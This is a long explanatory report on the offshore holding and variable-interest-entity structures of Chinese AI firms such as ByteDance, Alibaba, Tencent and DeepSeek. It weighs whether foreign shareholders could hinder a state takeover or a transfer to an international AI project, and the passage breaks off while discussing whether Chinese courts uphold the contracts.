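# Offshore structures and foreign shareholders in Chinese AI companies: would they hinder a state takeover or a transfer to an international project?

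## What is a variable interest entity, and why do Chinese technology firms use one?

Many Chinese AI developers ("labs") raise money through Cayman Islands holding companies that foreign investors partly own. If China agreed to put one of these labs into a joint AI project with other governments, would the foreign shareholders hinder the move?

Whether foreign shareholders would hinder a state takeover or a transfer to an international project depends on what they own. Often they own shares in an offshore company that controls part of the Chinese business through contracts. The Chinese company controlled this way is called a variable interest entity (VIE). The offshore group owns none of the VIE's shares but includes it in its accounts as if it were its own. China has never plainly approved or banned the arrangement.

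In a *takeover*, the Chinese state gains control of a lab's staff, models, computers and decisions, whether or not it acquires the lab's shares. An *international project* is a joint effort by several governments to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Such projects have been proposed, but none exists yet. A *handover* puts a lab, or its models, staff or computers, under an international project. The Chinese government could take over a lab and keep it, and a lab's owners could in principle agree to a handover without a takeover. The legal writing on VIEs mostly concerns listings, tax and the risks to investors, so any conclusions drawn from it about an international AI project are inferences.

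### The chain of companies

The investors at the top of the structure are venture capital funds, stock market buyers and the founders. They hold shares in an offshore holding company in the Cayman Islands, which does little except raise money and own other companies. According to *Understanding China's Variable-Interest Entities* (2021), a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, each founder normally sets up a separate company in the British Virgin Islands, and these companies become the Cayman company's first shareholders. Chinese law treats this as a round-trip investment, one that leaves China and comes back, so the founders need approval from the currency regulator, the State Administration of Foreign Exchange. Holding their shares through the British Virgin Islands companies means the founders don't have to change their registration in China every time a new investor buys into the Cayman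 company.

The Cayman company owns a company in Hong Kong, mostly for tax reasons, and the Hong Kong company owns the foreign-owned subsidiary, a mainland Chinese company whose shares all belong to the offshore group. Lawyers call this subsidiary a WFOE, for wholly foreign-owned enterprise. So far, each company owns the shares of the one below it, as in an ordinary multinational group.

The chain of share ownership ends there. Another mainland company, the onshore licensed company, holds the licences for the restricted part of the business, such as running a commercial website or app. This company is the VIE, and Chinese citizens own it. Alibaba (2026), the e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen AI models, warns in its annual report that its investors may never hold equity in its VIEs under current Chinese law.

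The Chinese citizens at the end of the chain are the nominee shareholders. They legally own the licensed company but hold its shares for the group's purposes. Baidu, the search and AI company, uses directors and employees, chosen partly for their length of service and loyalty. It also discloses that it has no arrangements for conflicts of interest between these people and the company. Alibaba has replaced the individual owners of most of its VIEs with layers of entities: a Chinese limited company owns the VIE, two partnerships each own half of that company, and Chinese members of Alibaba's management ultimately own the partnerships. Presumably this makes the group less dependent on any one person, though legal title still rests with a handful of insiders, all of them Chinese citizens.

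### What each contract replaces

Someone who owns a company outright receives its profits, votes at its meetings and can sell it. The foreign-owned subsidiary has none of these rights over the licensed company, so the group's lawyers recreate each one through contracts that the subsidiary signs with the licensed company and its nominee shareholders.

The subsidiary collects the licensed company's profit through an *exclusive service agreement*. It supplies technical services and proposes a fee for them that absorbs nearly all the profit. According to Alibaba's accounts, its major VIEs paid 21.5 billion yuan in such fees in the year to March 2026 and ended with an operating loss of 187 million yuan. Without the fees, they would have made an operating profit of roughly 21.3 billion yuan.

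Under a *proxy agreement*, the nominee shareholders irrevocably authorise a person chosen by the subsidiary to vote their shares and appoint the directors.

Ownership is harder to imitate because the law restricts it. The usual substitute is a *call option*, a right to acquire the nominees' shares later. Baidu's group can exercise its option when, and to the extent that, Chinese law permits. The price of such options is typically nominal or already paid, according to *Variable Interest Entity Risks and Governance* (Li, 2022), a law journal note. If China dropped its ownership limits, a group with such an option could turn its VIE into an ordinary subsidiary at almost no cost.

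Finally, a *loan agreement* and a *share pledge* protect the subsidiary if the nominees break their agreements. The subsidiary lends the nominees money to acquire or fund the licensed company, and they pledge all their shares as security for the loan and for the performance of the other contracts. If they break an agreement, the subsidiary can sell the pledged shares and be paid first from the proceeds. The sale would not necessarily give it control of the company, because in a business closed to foreigners the buyer would presumably have to be Chinese.

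According to Li, the contracts usually also entitle the subsidiary to all of the licensed company's intellectual property, which the licensed company assigns to it. This right probably matters more for an AI lab than for a shopping site.

The contracts work much like ownership as long as everyone cooperates. If a nominee refuses, a majority shareholder could vote out the directors, but the subsidiary has to enforce a contract under Chinese law, before Chinese arbitrators or courts, and it is unsettled whether they would uphold it. Winston & Strawn's lawyers describe several occasions on which VIEs apparently broke their contracts and the parties negotiated instead of suing. They think foreign investors bargain from a weak position in such cases. They also note that the founders' own lawyers have often drafted the contracts that are supposed to restrain the founders.

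### Following the money

Suppose the licensed company makes 40 million yuan and pays all of it to the foreign-owned subsidiary as a service fee. The licensed company then has no profit and owes no income tax. The subsidiary pays 25% income tax on the 40 million (10 million) and pays out the remaining 30 million as a dividend. China withholds 10% of the dividend (3 million) as it leaves the country, and the offshore holding company receives 27 million yuan.

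This simplified calculation assumes that the subsidiary has no costs of its own and ignores value-added tax on the fee. The tax rates also vary. A tax guide on the web portal NetEase gives 25% as the standard income tax rate but 15% for recognised high-technology firms. Alibaba puts the withholding tax at 5% to 10%, and the Hong Kong company is there to get the lower rate. With 15% income tax and 5% withholding tax, the offshore company would receive 32.3 million yuan instead of 27 million.

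Other rules can delay or limit payments. A Chinese company may pay dividends only out of retained earnings, and must put part of each year's profit into a reserve until the reserve equals half of its registered capital. So some of the 30 million might have to stay in the company. Currency controls apply to any money that leaves. Alibaba also warns that the tax authority may scrutinize the contracts.

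For a young AI lab, money may flow in the opposite direction from the example. A lab that spends more than it earns has no profit to pass up the chain, and its investors' dollars go down the chain to pay for researchers and computers. Even Alibaba, which is profitable, sent its major VIEs 72.5 billion yuan in loans and repayments in the year to March 2026 and got back 47.4 billion, including service fees. Investors in a lab mostly hope to profit from a later sale or stock-market listing, so the votes and the call option are probably worth more to them than the service fee.

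### Why the structure arose

The structure dates from the first internet boom, when Chinese start-ups needed money they could not easily get at home. Gary Rieschel, a co-founder of the venture firm Qiming, says in The Wire China's *China's Shell Game* (2021) that companies had to show three years of profit growth to list in China, and technology firms did not qualify. State banks were not much help either. American venture funds were willing to invest, but they wanted a company whose shares they could eventually sell on an American exchange.

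InternetNews' *Sina.com*, a report from the time, describes Chinese rules as forbidding foreign investment in internet content providers. Sina, a web portal with offices in Beijing and Silicon Valley, got most of its money from American backers. To get permission for a US listing, it turned over rights in December 1999 to a sister company that Chinese investors owned. It listed on Nasdaq in April 2000 and raised $68 million.

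Tae Hea Nahm, one of Sina's legal advisers, told The Wire China that the problem was balancing two interests. The government regarded an internet company as a media property and did not want foreigners to control it, while investors wanted a part in the boom. Nahm recalls that Sina's lawyers consulted regulators in both countries. Neither country's regulators publicly endorsed the structure, but both let the listing go ahead.

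China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had already tried something similar. It took foreign money through a layered arrangement known as "China-China-Foreign", which collapsed and shut out the foreign telecoms firms. Lawyers knew that Sina's version was risky too, and one told clients that it was "like riding your bicycle along the edge of a cliff". But nobody stopped Sina, and other companies copied it. NetEase and Sohu listed three months later with the same structure, according to Caixin's *Two-Decade Run on Wall Street Nears End for Internet Trailblazer Sina* (2020). Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance later adopted it as well.

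The restriction that Sina worked around survives in a milder form. It now stands in the negative list, China's official list of activities in which the state restricts or prohibits foreign investment. Anything off the list is open to foreigners on the same terms as to Chinese investors. The current wording is in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)* (2024). Two entries matter for internet firms:

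- Foreigners may own at most 50% of a company that provides value-added telecommunications services, with exceptions for e-commerce and a few others.
- Foreigners may not invest at all in internet news, online publishing, online audio-visual programmes or most online cultural businesses.

Developing AI models is not on the list, so a lab that only trained models could apparently be wholly foreign-owned. But a lab that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may well need a telecoms licence, and the service might also count as one of the prohibited content businesses. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) describes large language models as a grey area for foreign investment, given the rules on data security, privacy, algorithms and the registration of AI services. A lab that keeps a VIE is therefore partly protecting itself in case the authorities,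 who have not settled the question, decide that the limits on foreign ownership apply to it.

The government has meanwhile lifted the 50% telecoms cap in pilot zones that include Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs* (Jiang, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had licensed 166 foreign companies there, for services such as data centres, internet access and information services. An analyst quoted in the article expects little effect on the domestic market. The government's plan for trade in services in 2026–30 promises steadily wider access to the sector, according to Global Times' *China unveils 5-year services trade plan to widen market access*. If this continues, more foreign-owned subsidiaries will be able to hold a telecoms licence themselves, which will weaken one of the main reasons for having a VIE. The pilots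 do not change the outright bans on foreign investment in news, publishing and audio-visual services.

If China wanted an international project to own shares in a Chinese lab, the negative list would probably not prevent it, because the notes to the list contain two exceptions. The State Council, China's cabinet, can exempt a specific foreign investment, and if a treaty that China has joined gives foreign investors better access, the treaty prevails. This conclusion is based only on the wording of the notes, since there is no such project to test it on.

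### The accounting rule behind the name

"Variable interest entity" is a term from American accounting, and it is newer than the structure it describes. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had kept special-purpose companies off its books. US standard-setters responded with stricter rules on which companies a group must include in its accounts, and Li traces the term to that response. According to Winston & Strawn's guide, the rule is FIN 46(R). It can require a group to include a company in which it owns no shares.

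A group consolidates a VIE, meaning it adds the VIE's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own, if it is the VIE's "primary beneficiary". According to Alibaba's report, the group must have the power to direct the VIE's activities and must either have to absorb its losses or have a right to its benefits. In a Chinese VIE, the group gets this power from the proxy agreement and its right to the benefits from the service agreement.

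The consolidation rule was a response to a company that hid its liabilities, but Chinese groups use it to include their VIEs' revenue in their accounts. VIEs brought in 50% of Baidu's external revenue in 2025. Without consolidation, that revenue would not appear in the accounts that investors read.

The group consolidates the VIE because it is judged to control and benefit from it under American accounting standards, but this does not make the group its owner under Chinese law. The group can consolidate the VIE only while the contracts remain effective. Alibaba and Baidu both warn that they would have to stop consolidating their VIEs if they lost control of them.

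### Offshore ownership without a VIE

A Chinese firm can have a Cayman parent without using a VIE. The wider term, *red-chip structure*, covers any arrangement in which an offshore company owns or controls a mainly Chinese business. Huang, Hu and colleagues at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons distinguish structures that connect the offshore company to the business through equity from those that use VIE contracts. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) traces red chips back to state firms that listed in Hong Kong in the 1990s. Companies in sectors open to foreign investment use direct equity, while those in restricted sectors, such as the internet and gaming, use contracts.

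A firm that designs chips can do all the work in its foreign-owned subsidiary, because chip design is not on the negative list. It needs no licensed company or nominees, so investors in the firm indirectly own the business that does the work.

Chinese firms also have reasons to go offshore that are unrelated to restrictions on foreign ownership. The legal news site Conventus Law cites the obstacles to listing in mainland China and the greater flexibility that founders and investors get in raising money and selling their stakes. Caixin's list includes the chance for venture funds to cash out in dollars, share classes that give founders extra votes, stock incentives for staff, and lower tax. A lab could therefore drop its VIE contracts and still have a Cayman parent with foreign shareholders. *Onshoring* goes further by dissolving the offshore structure, so that the investors hold shares directly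 in a Chinese company.

### Where the lab itself sits

In 2021 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that people who buy these shares get exposure to the Chinese operating company only through service and other contracts. This is true of the licensed company but not of the whole group, because the foreign-owned subsidiary is also a Chinese operating company, and the offshore group owns it through ordinary shares.

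The split of the business between VIEs and subsidiaries varies widely from company to company. Alibaba's VIEs hold licences and the assets for regulated activities, while its subsidiaries hold most of the rest. In the year to March 2026, the major VIEs earned 119.6 billion yuan of the group's 1,023.7 billion in revenue, or about 12%. They held about 15% of its property, equipment and intangible assets. Baidu's VIEs, by contrast, hold most of its assets, including licences.

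The share of assets held in VIEs can also change. A year earlier, the major VIEs held only about 8% of Alibaba's property, equipment and intangible assets, and the value of their holding more than doubled over the year, from 18.4 billion yuan to 43.9 billion. AI hardware is a plausible cause. One of the VIEs is Alibaba Cloud Computing, and selling data-centre services is a licensed telecoms business, which gives Alibaba a reason to hold the machines in a VIE.

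For any particular lab, one needs to know which company employs the researchers, which owns the code and patents, which owns or rents the computers, and which holds the licences. The VIE will normally hold the licences. If the contracts follow the pattern Li describes, the foreign-owned subsidiary will own the intellectual property. It could also employ the staff and own or rent the computers, since the negative list does not restrict training models.

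If a Chinese court or ministry voided the VIE contracts of a lab arranged this way, the offshore group would lose the licensed company and, with it, the right to serve the Chinese public. It would still own the subsidiary, which owns the code. Voiding the contracts would therefore not give the government the models. To get them, it would have to buy the subsidiary, expropriate it, or obtain what it wanted through the staff and managers without touching the shares. In a lab structured like Baidu, however, Chinese citizens already hold legal title to the company with most of the assets, and the foreign investors' claim to those assets rests only on the contracts.

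## Who owns the Chinese firms that build frontier AI?

A foreign shareholder's power to obstruct a takeover depends on which company issued the shares and what rights come with them. Chinese technology firms often divide these rights among different people.

An investor's most basic right is a *claim on profit*, meaning a portion of any dividends and of the price if someone buys the company. A *vote* lets the investor help choose the directors and approve major changes. Some investors also negotiate a *veto*, so that certain decisions need their consent, or a *redemption right*, which lets them make the company buy back their shares if, for example, it has not gone public by a set date.

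An investor with only a claim on profit may lose billions in a takeover and have no way to stop it. Investors with votes or vetoes can block decisions the company itself has to make, such as selling a subsidiary to an international project, but they can do little if a ministry withdraws a licence or gives orders to the staff. A redemption right lets investors demand money from the company, possibly more than it has.

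### ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and its Doubao chatbot is the most popular in China. The company has never listed on a stock exchange and does not publish its shareholder register, so most of what outsiders know about its ownership comes from company statements or leaks.

The usual breakdown of ByteDance's ownership comes from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, who told the US Congress in March 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60%, the founders about 20% and employees about 20%. Chew had a reason to stress the foreign share because Congress was discussing a ban on TikTok, but the company gave almost the same figures in court in 2024. All of these shares are in ByteDance's Cayman Islands holding company.

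ByteDance's largest foreign shareholder is probably Susquehanna International Group (SIG), an American trading firm. The common estimate that SIG owns about 15% comes from a 2023 Wall Street Journal article that relied on unnamed sources. Daily Sabah's *ByteDance valued at $550B in reported share sale by General Atlantic* (2026), a Reuters story, also lists General Atlantic and KKR from the United States, the venture firm HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and China's Primavera Capital as investors. It does not list SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, whose Vision Fund invested in ByteDance in 2018. The size of any current SoftBank holding is unconfirmed.

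Some of these investors want to cash out. General Atlantic first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion. In early 2026 it began selling some of its shares at a $550 billion valuation, partly because some of its funds were nearing the end of their terms. HSG was raising a new fund to take over shares held by its maturing funds. Such investors presumably care more about the price they get than about who runs Doubao, and they might even welcome a takeover at a fair price.

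ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about a fifth of its shares. Press reports credit him with more than half of the votes, which implies that his shares carry extra votes. If those reports are right, foreign investors cannot outvote him at a shareholders' meeting, even with 60% of the shares. They do have a voice on the board, where Bill Ford, General Atlantic's chief executive, had a seat as of February 2026.

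The foreign investors have the most leverage through their redemption right. ByteDance must either go public by a set deadline or let its external shareholders sell back their entire stakes. In November 2026 it proposed postponing this deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*. The existing deadline therefore seems to be 11 December 2026. Whether the investors have agreed is not public.

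ByteDance could hardly afford to honour the right in full. At the $400 billion valuation, 60% of the company is worth $240 billion, and Reuters put its 2025 profit at up to about $48 billion. Cayman law also generally forbids a company to redeem shares out of its capital if the payment would leave it unable to pay its debts. The redemption price is unknown because the terms that determine which valuation applies are private. General Atlantic's sale in February valued the company at $150 billion more than the November buyback did.

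In the same letter ByteDance offered to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from investors, at $241.35 each. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance offers investors US$5 billion share buy-back amid stalled IPO plans* describes an earlier offer, from December 2023, that valued the company at $268 billion. The buybacks barely change who owns ByteDance. If the global investors took up the whole $6 billion offer and nobody else sold, their stake would fall from 60% to about 59.4%.

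The letter also described a plan to give staff in the AI division 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. Holders of tracking shares normally do not own the part of the company that the shares track. The plan could matter for a handover because ByteDance will need a way to value its AI business separately from Douyin and TikTok. A government that wanted only the AI business would then have a starting point for a price.

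Investors in private companies often have vetoes too, for instance over a sale of the company or a change to their share rights. ByteDance's shareholder agreements are not public, so it is not publicly known whether SIG or General Atlantic could block a transfer of the AI division.

### The state's 1%

The Chinese state already has a seat on the board of one ByteDance company. In April 2021 WangTouZhongWen, a state-backed firm, took a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and appointed one of its three directors. WangTouZhongWen's owners include a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Beijing ByteDance Technology is now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. ByteDance says the stake does not affect its business outside China.

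People call such a holding a *golden share*. In China it is typically a stake of about 1% that comes with a board seat and, according to press reports, some say over content. Its exact powers depend on the company's articles and shareholder agreements, which outsiders rarely see. Elsewhere, the term usually means a share that a government keeps when it privatises a company so that it can veto certain decisions.

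The Beijing company looks like a VIE, because Zhang Yiming was its main owner of record before the deal. Press reports often call it a ByteDance subsidiary. If it is a VIE, the state put its director into the one part of the group where the foreign investors hold no shares, and did not need to buy anything from them.

The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a state fund had taken a similar 1% stake in Guangzhou Lujiao, a small Alibaba media unit, and that officials were discussing one in a Tencent company. A director with one vote in three cannot hand over a lab, but the seat gives the state early knowledge of the company's plans and a formal place to object to them. The regulator has power over licences with or without the share.

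### Alibaba after SoftBank

SoftBank has disposed of nearly all of its stake in Alibaba, which was about 34% when Alibaba listed in New York in 2014.

SoftBank did so mostly through *prepaid forward contracts*, in which a bank pays cash at once and SoftBank promises to settle later, either with Alibaba shares (physical settlement) or with money. Because settlement can come years after the payment, SoftBank continued to appear as a large shareholder long after it had raised money on the shares.

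The main steps were these:

- In August 2022 SoftBank's board approved the early settlement of contracts over as many as 242 million American depositary receipts, according to a statement that Caproasia reproduces. Each receipt stands for eight shares, so this was up to 1.94 billion shares. SoftBank expected its stake to fall from 23.7% to 14.6%.
- By January 2024 one SoftBank subsidiary had handed over 512.3 million shares under contracts from 2020, as recorded in SoftBank Group's *Recognition of Gain on Sale of Investment Securities in Non-Consolidated Financial Results*. Some of these may also be part of the 2022 total.
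- Another subsidiary handed over 304 million shares between May and July 2024, according to a later SoftBank Group notice with the same title.
- Two more subsidiaries delivered 198.6 million shares in November and December 2024, as SoftBank Group reported in a third notice.

The last three items add up to about 1.01 billion shares, or 5.4% of Alibaba's outstanding shares in May 2026. SoftBank has apparently delivered more since then. Envalith, a website that summarises company filings, lists a loss of 169.9 billion yen on settling another Alibaba contract, seemingly in the year to March 2026.

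SoftBank probably still owns less than 5% of Alibaba, though the exact figure is unconfirmed. Alibaba has to list every holder it knows to own 5% or more, and its table for May 2026 contains only its own directors and executive officers. In its 2022 accounts, SoftBank still treated Alibaba as an associate, a company over which it had significant influence. By the end of 2024, it treated its remaining shares as an ordinary financial investment.

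No shareholder now owns as much of Alibaba as SoftBank once did. Alibaba's directors and executive officers together own 1.9%, mostly held by the chairman, Joe Tsai. According to Alibaba, shareholders with registered addresses in the United States hold 22.4%. This figure includes brokers and banks that hold shares for clients, who may live anywhere, and leaves out Americans who hold their shares through Hong Kong.

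In August 2026 Alibaba also sold 710 million new shares in Hong Kong, equal to 3.6% of its shares after the sale, raising HK$80 billion for chips, AI infrastructure and models. A person quoted in The Standard's *Alibaba shares fall 8 percent after HK$80 billion Hong Kong share sale* said the buyers included the Qatar Investment Authority and Norges, which manages Norway's state fund. If China took over Alibaba's AI business without paying for it, some of the losses would therefore fall on other governments, possibly including ones that China wanted in an international project.

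Foreign shareholders in Alibaba have a claim on its profit. The company declared a dividend of $2.5 billion for the year to March 2026, out of a net income of $14.8 billion. Each share carries one vote, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the Partnership may appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this arrangement takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting. Ordinary shareholders have no right to make the company buy back their shares. They can sell on the stock exchange, but the price may already have fallen.

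### What Alibaba keeps in its VIEs

In March 2026, the major VIEs held about 7% of Alibaba's total assets, even less than their 12% share of its revenue. They had 175.8 billion yuan of assets, but 41.9 billion of this was owed to them by other Alibaba companies. Excluding that debt leaves 133.9 billion, out of 1,909.6 billion for the whole group.

Alibaba's VIEs have almost no capital of their own. They had debts of 174.5 billion yuan, including 104.7 billion owed to other companies in the group. After subtracting what the group owed them, they owed it 62.8 billion yuan. So if the state seized the VIEs, the rest of Alibaba would still be their largest creditor, at least on paper. It would have a claim for repayment under Chinese law that does not depend on whether the VIE contracts are valid, unless a court treated the loans as part of the same scheme. This is an inference from the accounts,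 and nobody has tested it.

Alibaba names the same four managers as nominee shareholders of the VIEs behind Taobao, Tmall and the cloud business: Jessie Junfang Zheng, Xiaofeng Shao, Zeming Wu and Fang Jiang. Jiang appears to be the executive officer listed elsewhere as Jane Fang Jiang, who owns 28.7 million Alibaba shares, worth about HK$3.2 billion at the price of the August share sale. A nominee with that many shares has a strong reason to honour the contracts in a private dispute, since taking a VIE would damage the shares' value. The shareholding would be a much weaker protection if the government asked the nominee to break the contracts.

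Alibaba's AI business is spread across several parts of the group. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the Qwen models and the apps built on them under the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group, while the Cloud Intelligence Group rents out computing power. T-Head, which designs the group's AI chips, is a subsidiary. Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. is a variable interest entity (VIE).

Qwen belongs to Token Hub, but Token Hub is a business group, which is a management unit and not a legal entity, so this does not show which company owns the models or employs the researchers. Since most of Alibaba's assets are in subsidiaries, foreign shareholders probably own the chip designer and most of the model development indirectly through ordinary shares, and have only contracts over part of the cloud business. A government that wanted the whole operation would have to deal with both the shareholdings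 and the contracts.

### Tencent

Tencent, which runs WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models, is also a Cayman company with VIEs. Unlike Alibaba, it still has a large foreign shareholder. Prosus, a Dutch-listed technology investor controlled by Naspers of South Africa, owned a little less than a quarter of Tencent in 2025. Prosus sold $14.7 billion of Tencent shares in 2021 (The Business Times, *Alibaba raises US$10 billion in record Hong Kong share sale*). Since 2022 it has sold more to buy back its own shares, so its stake in late 2026 may well be lower. Ma Huateng, Tencent's co-founder and chairman, owned about 8%.

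Each Tencent share has one vote, so Prosus is probably closer to having a veto than ByteDance's outside investors are. Hong Kong's listing rules require a three-quarters majority to change a company's constitution. Prosus holds just under a quarter of the shares, and because many other holders don't vote, it could perhaps block such a change alone. It could not stop Tencent's management from lending researchers or licensing a model to a state project if the board considered that ordinary business.

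### Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu

The younger labs have raised money both offshore and at home, and much less is public about the unlisted ones.

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, grew under a Cayman Islands parent company. Alibaba invested about $800 million in it and owned roughly 36% in 2024, though later funding rounds have reduced that share. Moonshot raised another $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Fortune, and by May it was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. StepFun, a Shanghai lab whose backers include Tencent and investment funds of the Shanghai government, raised $717 million at about the time of Moonshot's January round. Both labs began moving their ownership onshore in 2026.

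New American investment has become scarce. Since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from backing certain Chinese AI and chip companies. In late April 2026 China's planning agency, the NDRC, told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government approval. The American stakes in these firms are therefore mostly old, and they will probably shrink as the firms raise money from other investors.

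MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but their ownership structures differ. MiniMax is a Cayman company whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Alibaba owned more than a tenth of it before the listing. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, is a mainland Chinese company that sold its own shares in Hong Kong. A foreigner who buys those shares owns part of the Chinese company directly, without a Cayman parent or VIE contracts.

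The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets* lists Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among Zhipu's backers. Its other investors include the investment funds of several Chinese cities, including Beijing, Hangzhou and Zhuhai, and Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Zhipu shows that a Chinese lab can have foreign shareholders without an offshore structure.

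Alibaba and Tencent, which own parts of several of these labs, are hard to classify as foreign or Chinese. Both are Cayman companies with many shareholders abroad, but Chinese managers run them from China. When Alibaba invests in Moonshot's Cayman parent, it is legally a foreign shareholder, but it would find it very hard to defy Beijing. The foreign share of a lab's ownership can therefore overstate how much resistance the government would meet.

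### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, by contrast, took no outside money for years. Its founder, the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, funded it himself. The company that runs it is in Hangzhou and has no known offshore parent.

That changed with two large funding rounds in 2026. In June, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang, who had owned nearly 90% of the company, contributed the most, around $3 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan, and companies linked to the battery maker CATL put in about 5 billion.

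Most outside investors in DeepSeek had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, with a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. The exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports.

Early accounts exaggerated the state's role in this round. In May, Fortune described a government chip fund as the lead investor. Under earlier plans the AI fund might have led the round, but it invested only about $150 million, or roughly 0.3% of the company at a $50 billion valuation. This small state stake looks a little like a golden share because it carries votes and the private investors alongside it have none, but nothing published indicates that it comes with a board seat or a veto.

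The second round, in the autumn, was twice as large. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, which draws on Chinese company registry data. The money came through Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek and took in 31 new partners. Liang, the founder, controls the partnership's managing partner through a company he owns 99% of. Investors had almost no room to negotiate and received little information.

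Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, with 9.57% of the partnership each. Tencent's stake is equivalent to about 1.65% of DeepSeek, plus any stake it kept from June. Tencent's foreign shareholders therefore indirectly own a very small share of DeepSeek but have no say in it.

State money was more prominent in this round. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined, and state investors together supplied more than a fifth of the capital, though some stayed out because of the structure. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. But most of this money bought a claim on profits without voting rights.

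Liang's share can only be estimated. If the June valuation was close to $50 billion, the two rounds would have reduced his share from nearly 90% to a little over two thirds. A stock-market listing would reduce it further. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and plans to begin the process before the end of 2026.

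If Beijing wanted to place DeepSeek in an international project, it would need Liang's cooperation or a way to force it. No foreign shareholder is known to have a vote, a veto or a redemption right that could interfere. The investors who might complain about losing money are mostly Chinese companies and state institutions, which the government can deal with domestically.

### The eight firms compared

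The table shows ownership in late 2026, as far as it is known. Figures with an earlier year may have changed, and "unconfirmed" means that no reliable public figure or document confirms the entry. Alibaba and Tencent are listed among the foreign holders because they are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

| Firm | Place of incorporation | VIE | Main foreign holders | Who controls the votes | State stakes |
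|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | Yes | SIG (estimated 15%), General Atlantic, KKR | Zhang Yiming, reportedly with more than half | 1% of a Beijing company, with one of three board seats |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Yes | No known holder of 5% or more; many small ones | One vote per share, but the Alibaba Partnership nominates most directors | 1% of a media unit (2023) |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands | Yes | Prosus (just under 25% in 2025) | One vote per share; no majority holder | Talks about a golden share in 2023; outcome unconfirmed |
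| Moonshot | Cayman Islands; moving onshore | Unconfirmed | Alibaba (about 36% in 2024, less now) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| StepFun | Offshore parent; moving onshore | Unconfirmed | Tencent (size unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Shanghai government funds |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | Unconfirmed | Alibaba (more than 10% before listing) | Founders, through extra votes | Unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | Mainland China | No | Prosperity7, Alibaba, Tencent, buyers in Hong Kong | Founders' group, with the largest block | Funds of Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and other cities |
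| DeepSeek | Mainland China | None known | Tencent, through a Chinese partnership | Liang Wenfeng | National AI fund, with votes; over a fifth of the second round's money |

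## Do Chinese courts and regulators treat the contracts as valid?

At ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, foreign shareholders have only contractual rights over the licensed companies, and it is uncertain whether a Chinese court would enforce those contracts. No Chinese statute approves VIE contracts or bans them in general. Arbitrators in Shanghai voided one set in 2010–11, and China's Supreme People's Court later avoided ruling on another. The structure has still spread, and by 2017 about 200 Chinese companies listed in the United States, roughly half the total, used it.

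### The argument against the contracts

A foreign investor cannot legally own a Chinese news site, but VIE contracts give the investor's group the site's profits, its shareholders' voting rights and an option to buy its shares. Opponents conclude that the contracts evade the negative list. A court that judged the contracts by their effect would find a foreign investment in a prohibited business.

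A court needs a legal ground to void a contract, and two articles of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, might provide one. Article 153 voids acts that violate a mandatory provision of a law or administrative regulation, unless the provision is not meant to void them. It also voids acts that offend public order and good morals.

Article 146 covers sham transactions. Its wording comes from an earlier statute, translated in China Daily's *General Provisions of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). An act "based on false expression of intent" is invalid, and whether any deal hidden behind it is valid depends on the rules for that kind of deal. If a loan and a service agreement hid the sale of a news site to a foreigner, a court would disregard the two contracts and ask whether a foreigner may buy a news site.

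The 1999 Contract Law posed a greater risk to VIEs than the Civil Code that replaced it. Its Article 52 voided any contract that concealed an illegal purpose behind a lawful form, and opponents of VIEs relied on that vague phrase in all the main cases. The Code does not repeat it. Article 146 of the Code partly overlaps with the old rule but fits VIE contracts badly, because the parties usually mean what they sign, with the licensed company paying the fees and the nominees voting as instructed. An opponent today would therefore probably rely on Article 153, and would need to identify a mandatory rule against controlling a company by contract.

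### The argument for them

No statute contains such a rule for companies in general. *Legal Analysis on Recent Rulings related to VIE Structure* (2013), a client memo from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argues that each contract is ordinary. Shareholders may authorise someone else to exercise their rights, companies may buy services, and freedom of contract is a basic principle of Chinese law.

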